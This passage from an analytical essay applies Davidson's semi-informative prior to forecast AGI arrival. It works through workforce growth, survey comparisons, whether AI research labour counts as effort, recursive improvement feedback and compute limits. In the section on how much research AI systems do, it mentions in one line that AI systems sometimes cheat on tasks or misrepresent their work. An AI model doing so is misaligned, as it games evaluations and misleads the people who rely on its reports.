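The highest result is about three times the lowest, although the final workforce is dozens of times larger in the last row than in the first. If the whole field doubled every year from 2027, as the leading companies have done recently, it would become about a thousand times larger, but the chance would reach only 20%.

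The first-trial probability matters at least as much as workforce growth. With 11% growth throughout, the chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 is 2.1% for someone who began at 1/1,000 per year and 8.3% for someone who began at 1/100. With 30% growth since 2017, the chances are 4.8% and 17%. The higher reference rate of 8.6%, combined with the central first-trial probability, gives 3.2% with 11% growth throughout and 7.2% with 30% growth since 2017.

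In 2021, Davidson made a similar update in advance. He lowered his overall estimate for 2036, an average across trial definitions, from 8.0% to 4.6% on the assumption, since borne out, that AGI would not arrive by 2025. If only doublings of research effort count as trials, and growth is 11%, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 7.9% at the end of 2020 to 5.5% at the end of 2025. Most of this fall is because fewer years remain before 2036.

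### What happens when growth stops

Because recruitment is limited, the most realistic of the fast paths may be the one where the workforce grows rapidly until 2030 and then stops growing. The table compares this path with two where growth continues, showing the chance of AGI in individual years if it has not arrived earlier.

| Year | 30% growth from 2017 to 2030, then none | 30% growth since 2017, continuing | 11% growth throughout |
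|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.15% | 1.15% | 0.52% |
| 2030 | 1.16% | 1.16% | 0.51% |
| 2031 | 1.03% | 1.16% | 0.51% |
| 2033 | 0.70% | 1.15% | 0.51% |
| 2036 | 0.47% | 1.12% | 0.50% |

Once growth stops, the yearly chance of AGI falls by more than half in six years. By 2036 it is slightly lower than it would be with 11% growth, even though the field has nearly five times as many researchers. The field has already done so much research that each further year of work adds a smaller percentage to the total. By 2046, the yearly chance is 0.22%.

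AGI is therefore more likely in a year when inputs are growing fast than in a year after they have levelled off. Davidson's overall forecast shows the same pattern. It puts the chance of AGI at 7.5% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, or about 0.49% a year before 2036 and 0.23% a year afterwards. He assumes that after 2036 growth in the number of researchers slows to 4.3% and spending on computation stops rising. If he had counted only calendar years, the yearly chance would have fallen from 0.27% to 0.24%, so slower growth in inputs explains most of the drop.

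Another argument doesn't depend on counting doublings. Cunningham and colleagues point out that improvements in AI methods have historically depended on increasing computing power, and that shortages of electricity or capital, or slower economic growth, could limit further increases. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that AI systems draw about 9,400 megawatts, roughly as much as Switzerland or Austria. A fivefold rise would match the 47,000 megawatts that all the world's data centres now draw, excluding cryptocurrency mining.

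If computing power no longer grew in step with the workforce, progress would slow more than the table suggests. If researchers have a third of the influence on progress and computing power has the rest, as in an earlier example, doubling research effort with fixed computing power produces a third as much proportional progress as doubling both. On the path where hiring stops after 2030, the chance of AGI from 2031 to 2036 would then fall from 4.1% to 1.4%.

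This argument for an early arrival has two weaknesses. First, it relies on research getting harder. If every researcher-year were an equal trial, a large workforce that had stopped growing would still complete as many trials each year as it did at its peak. Second, the growth of inputs depends partly on progress. Davidson notes that companies would spend $100 billion on training a single system only if earlier investments had shown promising results. A plateau might therefore be a result of disappointing research rather than its cause, and a forecaster who sees growth stop would have to work out which.

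### Why current forecasts are higher

Most current forecasts give AGI a much higher chance of arriving in the 2030s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the central estimates from prediction markets and models of computing trends now fall in that decade. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. In the latest large survey of AI researchers that the review covers, from 2023, the median estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

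These forecasts are not all about the same event. The survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116, and Sarma and colleagues note that changes in wording alone can move answers by 10 to 15 years. The survey's question about machines that outperform humans at every task gives the fairest comparison, because such machines are close to Davidson's definition of AGI. With 11% growth, counting doublings gives a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2047, whereas the survey gives about 50%.

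Researchers and prediction markets have brought their dates for AGI forward as AI systems improved. But Davidson's method counts the passing years only as further failures, so its estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen.

Nearly all of this gap comes from evidence that the method excludes. In 2021 that evidence counted against AGI in the next few years. Davidson listed conducting scientific research, running a company and writing a novel among the tasks at which AI was not close to matching people. Five years later, the evidence raises the near-term forecast, as Cunningham and colleagues describe signs that AI systems are speeding up AI research.

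Moving from a 5% chance of AGI by 2036 to a 50% chance means raising the odds from 1:19 to 1:1. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who does this must think that the abilities of today's systems are 19 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. A forecaster who starts at 11%, the figure for the fastest path, needs a factor of only about eight.

Davidson's distribution makes a factor of 19 easier to reach than it may sound. At the end of 2026, half of the remaining probability lies more than 28.7 doublings away, which means at least a 400-million-fold increase in cumulative effort. If AGI were that remote, AI systems already contributing to AI research would be surprising, so such evidence mainly shifts probability from the distant tail to nearer possibilities.

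Suppose a forecaster concludes from current systems that AGI will take at most five more doublings of human research effort, a 32-fold increase in the total, and otherwise keeps Davidson's distribution. With 11% workforce growth, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 5% to 34%. With 30% growth since 2017, it rises from 11% to 76%. The gap between the two growth scenarios widens from six percentage points to 42, so better data on the number of researchers would be much more useful to this forecaster than to one who relies on the record of failures alone.

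## Does research done by AI systems count?

The forecasts so far have counted only human researchers. This was a safe simplification while AI systems did almost no research, but they now write most of the code at the companies that develop them and carry out some research tasks from start to finish. If their work adds to cumulative effort, the next doubling could come much sooner than expected from the number of people in the field.

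### Three counting rules

The simplest rule is to count human researchers and ignore AI labour. Davidson based the chance per doubling on how long human research fields took to reach their goals, and researchers in those fields also gained better tools, from calculators to search engines. Counting only humans treats AI as one more such tool. Davidson's method also requires a measure that reveals little about what AI systems can do, and a headcount meets that requirement. The rule fails once AI replaces researchers instead of helping them. If a company dismissed half its researchers because AI systems had taken over their work, its headcount would fall while its research sped up.

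Another rule weights each researcher by how much AI speeds up their work, so 1,000 researchers who get twice as much done count as 2,000. This fits the growth model better, because the number of researchers matters in Jones's equation only for the research they produce. The rule works well while AI does part of most people's jobs. If very few human researchers were left, the speed-up per person would be enormous and hard to interpret, and if none were left, the rule would count zero research effort.

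A forecaster could instead count AI systems as researchers, a rule that still works when no humans are involved. Cunningham and colleagues do something similar, combining human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into one measure of effort. They assume that every kind of effort builds on existing technology in the same way, so they can use the record of human research to predict what AI research would achieve.

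It is hard to say how many human researchers a running AI system is worth. Forethought notes that the first systems able to automate AI research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But Chan and colleagues calculate that if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

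Even with a correct conversion, a forecaster can't just add AI and human researchers together while some tasks still need people. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that complement each other, and AI can perform only some of them. He sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, so extra work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage of work on another. The table shows what his formula gives for a field where AI supplies ten times as much labour as humans do. Simple addition would give 11 in every row.

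| Share of research tasks AI can perform | Research output, compared with humans alone | Maximum with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0 times | 2.1 times |
| 50% | 4.3 times | 5.9 times |
| 80% | 9.9 times | 62 times |
| 95% | 11 times | about 2,200 times |

When AI can perform only a quarter of research tasks, running more copies of it barely speeds up research. A forecaster who counted those copies as research effort would record many doublings that brought hardly any progress.

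### What a tenfold increase would do

If a field's cumulative effort equals five years of work at its current rate, the next doubling will take five years with a constant workforce and no help from AI. If AI raises effective labour tenfold and labour then stays at that level, the doubling will take six months. AI research is probably in a similar position, with cumulative effort equal to about ten years of work at the current rate if its workforce has always grown by 11% a year, or about four years if growth rose to 30% in 2017.

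Crowding changes this result a lot. If λ is 0.5, the relevant quantity is the running total of the square root of labour. In a field that grew steadily to its present size, that total equals ten years of work at the current rate instead of five. Ten times as many researchers add to it only 3.2 times as fast, so the next doubling takes about three years.

| Change in research labour | Next doubling, λ = 1 | Next doubling, λ = 0.5 |
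|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 10 years |
| Ten times as many researchers | 0.5 years | 3.2 years |
| The same researchers, each ten times as fast | 0.5 years | 1 year |

Making researchers faster has a different effect from adding more of them, because crowding comes from people working in parallel. A researcher who works ten times as fast can finish one study before starting the next, whereas ten researchers may duplicate each other's work. Copies of a single AI model might duplicate more work than people do, since they are likely to have similar ideas.

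A one-off increase also makes trials more frequent only temporarily. With λ = 1, the first four doublings after the tenfold rise take six months, one year, two years and four years. AI labour has to keep growing for doublings to stay frequent.

### How much research AI systems do

AI systems do best on tasks with a clear measure of success. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled humans. It then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Tadepalli, this length has doubled every four to seven months on a set of software and research tasks. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023.

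Models have also become better at deciding what research to do next. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of human researchers and Claude models on AI research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026.

AI systems are less reliable at completing a whole research project. Trehan and Chopra (2026), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. But one automated system generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning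 workshop.

This unevenness makes it hard to convert the results into an equivalent number of human researchers. Success on long, checkable tasks can overstate what AI contributes to research as a whole. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems that do well on tests do not always make people more productive in practice.

Company records show rapid change but don't settle whether research done by AI systems counts. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Cunningham and colleagues report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

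Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a researcher can write far more code without learning much more. A 2025 study by Becker and colleagues even found that AI made experienced open-source developers less productive, although AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

Estimates of the overall speed-up come mainly from self-reports. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic staff reported about 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues think the higher figure is very likely an overestimate. The table shows what various speed-ups would imply if they applied to the whole field from the start of 2027 and then stayed constant. It uses Davidson's central inputs, 11% growth in the human workforce and λ = 1.

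| Speed-up | Source of the figure | Doublings from 2027 to 2036 | AGI from 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Human heads only | 1.5 | 5.0% |
| 1.4 | METR survey, lower figure | 1.8 | 6.0% |
| 2 | METR survey, upper figure | 2.2 | 7.2% |
| 4 | Anthropic staff | 3.1 | 9.6% |
| 10 | Illustration | 4.3 | 13% |

The lower rows probably exaggerate the effect across the field. If only 5,000 of 500,000 researchers became four times as productive, total effort would rise by 3%. But a constant speed-up is a cautious assumption when AI systems are improving this quickly.

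### Comparing AI research with older fields

If better tools count as extra research effort in AI, they should also count in the fields used for comparison. If tools have made researchers in every field 2% more productive each year, the reference growth rate rises from 4.3% to 6.4%, and AI's growth rate rises from 11% to 13.2%. The chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 then falls from 5.0% to 4.4% with no further speed-up, and from 9.6% to 8.1% with a fourfold speed-up from 2027. Counting tools only in AI is inconsistent, but the effect is fairly small, so this is a weak reason to ignore AI labour altogether.

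Davidson's reference rate comes from wage-adjusted spending rather than headcount, and research budgets pay for equipment as well as people. By that standard, money spent on running AI researchers would count as effort. A company that spent its whole research budget on salaries, and then the same amount again on AI systems, would have doubled its effort regardless of how much research those systems produced.

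### The circularity problem

A more serious objection is that counting AI systems as researchers can bring in evidence that the method is supposed to exclude. Davidson's imaginary forecaster knows how many AI researchers there are, but nothing about what AI systems can do. If the yearly bulletin reported that five million of the researchers were AI systems, each as good as a human expert, the forecaster would learn from an apparent measure of effort that AGI had arrived or was very close.

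The count would also be of little use for predicting AGI. If only AGI can do the work of a whole research field, the burst of trials it makes possible comes after AGI has arrived.

This objection is strongest for systems that replace researchers completely, and even those might fall short of AGI. Chan and colleagues think companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it is largely digital and has many clear measures of success. A system could therefore run an AI laboratory but be unable to teach a class or manage a factory. It might also cost more than the people it replaced, whereas AGI, as Davidson defines it, costs no more than a human.

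Partial automation comes even earlier. A programmer who works twice as fast with a coding assistant is doing more research, even though the assistant isn't AGI. Counting this extra work seems reasonable, because leaving it out would ignore a known change in the rate of research. But measuring the speed-up requires knowing something about what AI can do, so a forecaster who includes it no longer has a pure version of Davidson's prior.

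Davidson departs from this rule when he compares the value of research with that of computing power. He uses an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, and concedes in a footnote that his approach doesn't strictly allow this.

Counting AI's research as effort risks using the same evidence twice. The previous section described a forecaster who moves from a 5% chance of AGI by 2036 to 50% because of what current systems can do. If that forecaster first counts a fourfold speed-up, which raises the starting figure to 9.6%, and then makes the same adjustment for capabilities, they reach 67%. Some of the increase comes from counting AI's usefulness in research once as effort and again as a sign that AGI is near.

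A forecaster can avoid this by using capabilities to judge how much research remains and AI labour to judge how quickly researchers will do it. Suppose the forecaster judges from current systems that AGI is at most five doublings of effort away. With 11% growth in the human workforce, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 34% if AI contributes nothing and 65% if it makes the whole field four times as productive. This forecast no longer relies on the record of failures alone.

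AI labour may also weaken the premise that each doubling is equally likely to produce AGI. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could speed up research whose results are easy to check without helping much with other research. For example, if two steps of training each use half the computation and AI cuts the computation for one of them a thousandfold, the total falls by only about half. Doublings of effort that went mostly into such improvements would be less likely to produce AGI than earlier doublings by human researchers.

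### When better AI supplies more researchers

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers can multiply when their research succeeds. More efficient software lets a developer run more of them on the same hardware, and they can then improve the software further. Whether this feedback speeds up or fades depends on r, which for software is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles.

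Forethought gives the example of a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, they need three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, while the workforce only doubles.

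If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, although physical limits would end the process first. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, slows when it is below 1, and stays steady when it is 1.

The same condition determines how far apart the trials are in time. If AI does all the research and computing power is fixed, each doubling of cumulative effort takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. That is 23% longer at r = 0.7 and 29% less time at r = 1.5. Some published estimates of r for AI are below 1 and others are above it. Using values from 1.2 to 1.9, Chan and colleagues find that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed that high and nothing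 else held research back.

While people still do part of the research, the feedback also depends on how much research output rises as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Opus 4.7. With r at about 1, they calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power.

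They estimate the actual figure at about 9%, by spreading the fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic staff across the 16 points gained since February 2025. That is about 0.6 of the threshold. A twofold speed-up over the same period would give about 0.3. The table shows what these values mean for the field with five years of accumulated work, if the number of people and computing power stay fixed.

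| Feedback, as a fraction of the threshold | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help from AI) | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.3 | 4.5 years | 7.2 years | 11.8 years |
| 0.6 | 4.0 years | 5.3 years | 7.0 years |
| 1 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.5 | 2.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |

Even feedback well below the threshold makes a large difference to a forecast that counts doublings. At a feedback strength of 0.6, progress fades, but three doublings take about 16 years instead of 35. The strength is unlikely to stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

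Tadepalli shows that the threshold has two parts. AI has to become cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do, and it has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Rapid progress on one can't make up for slow progress on the other. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the spread of automation, both above the minimum of 1. But the uncertainty is so large that progress accelerates in only 49% of his simulations.

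### The limit from computing power

AI systems that do research also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work that did not directly train a released model. If the number of AI researchers grows tenfold and the capacity for experiments doesn't, many of the new researchers will have to wait to run theirs.

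How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. The table uses the earlier example of a field with five years of accumulated work. As in earlier examples, labour is assumed to start with a third of the influence on progress and computing power with the rest. An elasticity of 1 means labour can replace computing power fairly easily, and 0.5 means it can do so only to a limited extent.

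| Role of computing power | Gain from ten times the labour | Next doubling | Next doubling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not needed | 10 times | 0.5 years | Immediate |
| Elasticity of 1 | 2.2 times | 2.3 years | Immediate |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.5 years | 3.3 years |

In the last row, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would bring the next doubling forward by less than two years. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate the elasticity from changes in wages and computing costs was inconclusive.

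The size of useful experiments matters too. If researchers can test an idea on a small model and trust the result for a large one, a fixed stock of computers will support more experiments as software improves. But if each experiment has to grow along with the largest models, the same computers will support fewer and fewer. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data rule out a software-driven acceleration in the second case, but that it is unclear whether experiments have to grow.

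AI researchers could ease the shortage of computing power by choosing better experiments. Suppose they learned twice as much from the same computing power, which would be like having twice as many computers. With ten times the labour as well, the next doubling would take about 1.5 years at an elasticity of 1 and 1.8 years at 0.5. At 0.5, choosing better experiments would by itself speed up research as much as an unlimited supply of extra labour, so the quality of AI researchers could matter as much as their number.

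The world's AI computing capacity is also growing, by about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. This would relax the limit quickly if enough of the capacity went to experiments. Some delays would remain, because a single large training run can take three months or more regardless of how many AI researchers there are.

Davidson suggests that future work could define a trial as a 1% rise in a combination of labour and computing power. This definition would avoid counting a million AI researchers who have no computers to run experiments on as a million times the effort of one researcher. He leaves open how to set the first-trial probability under this definition.
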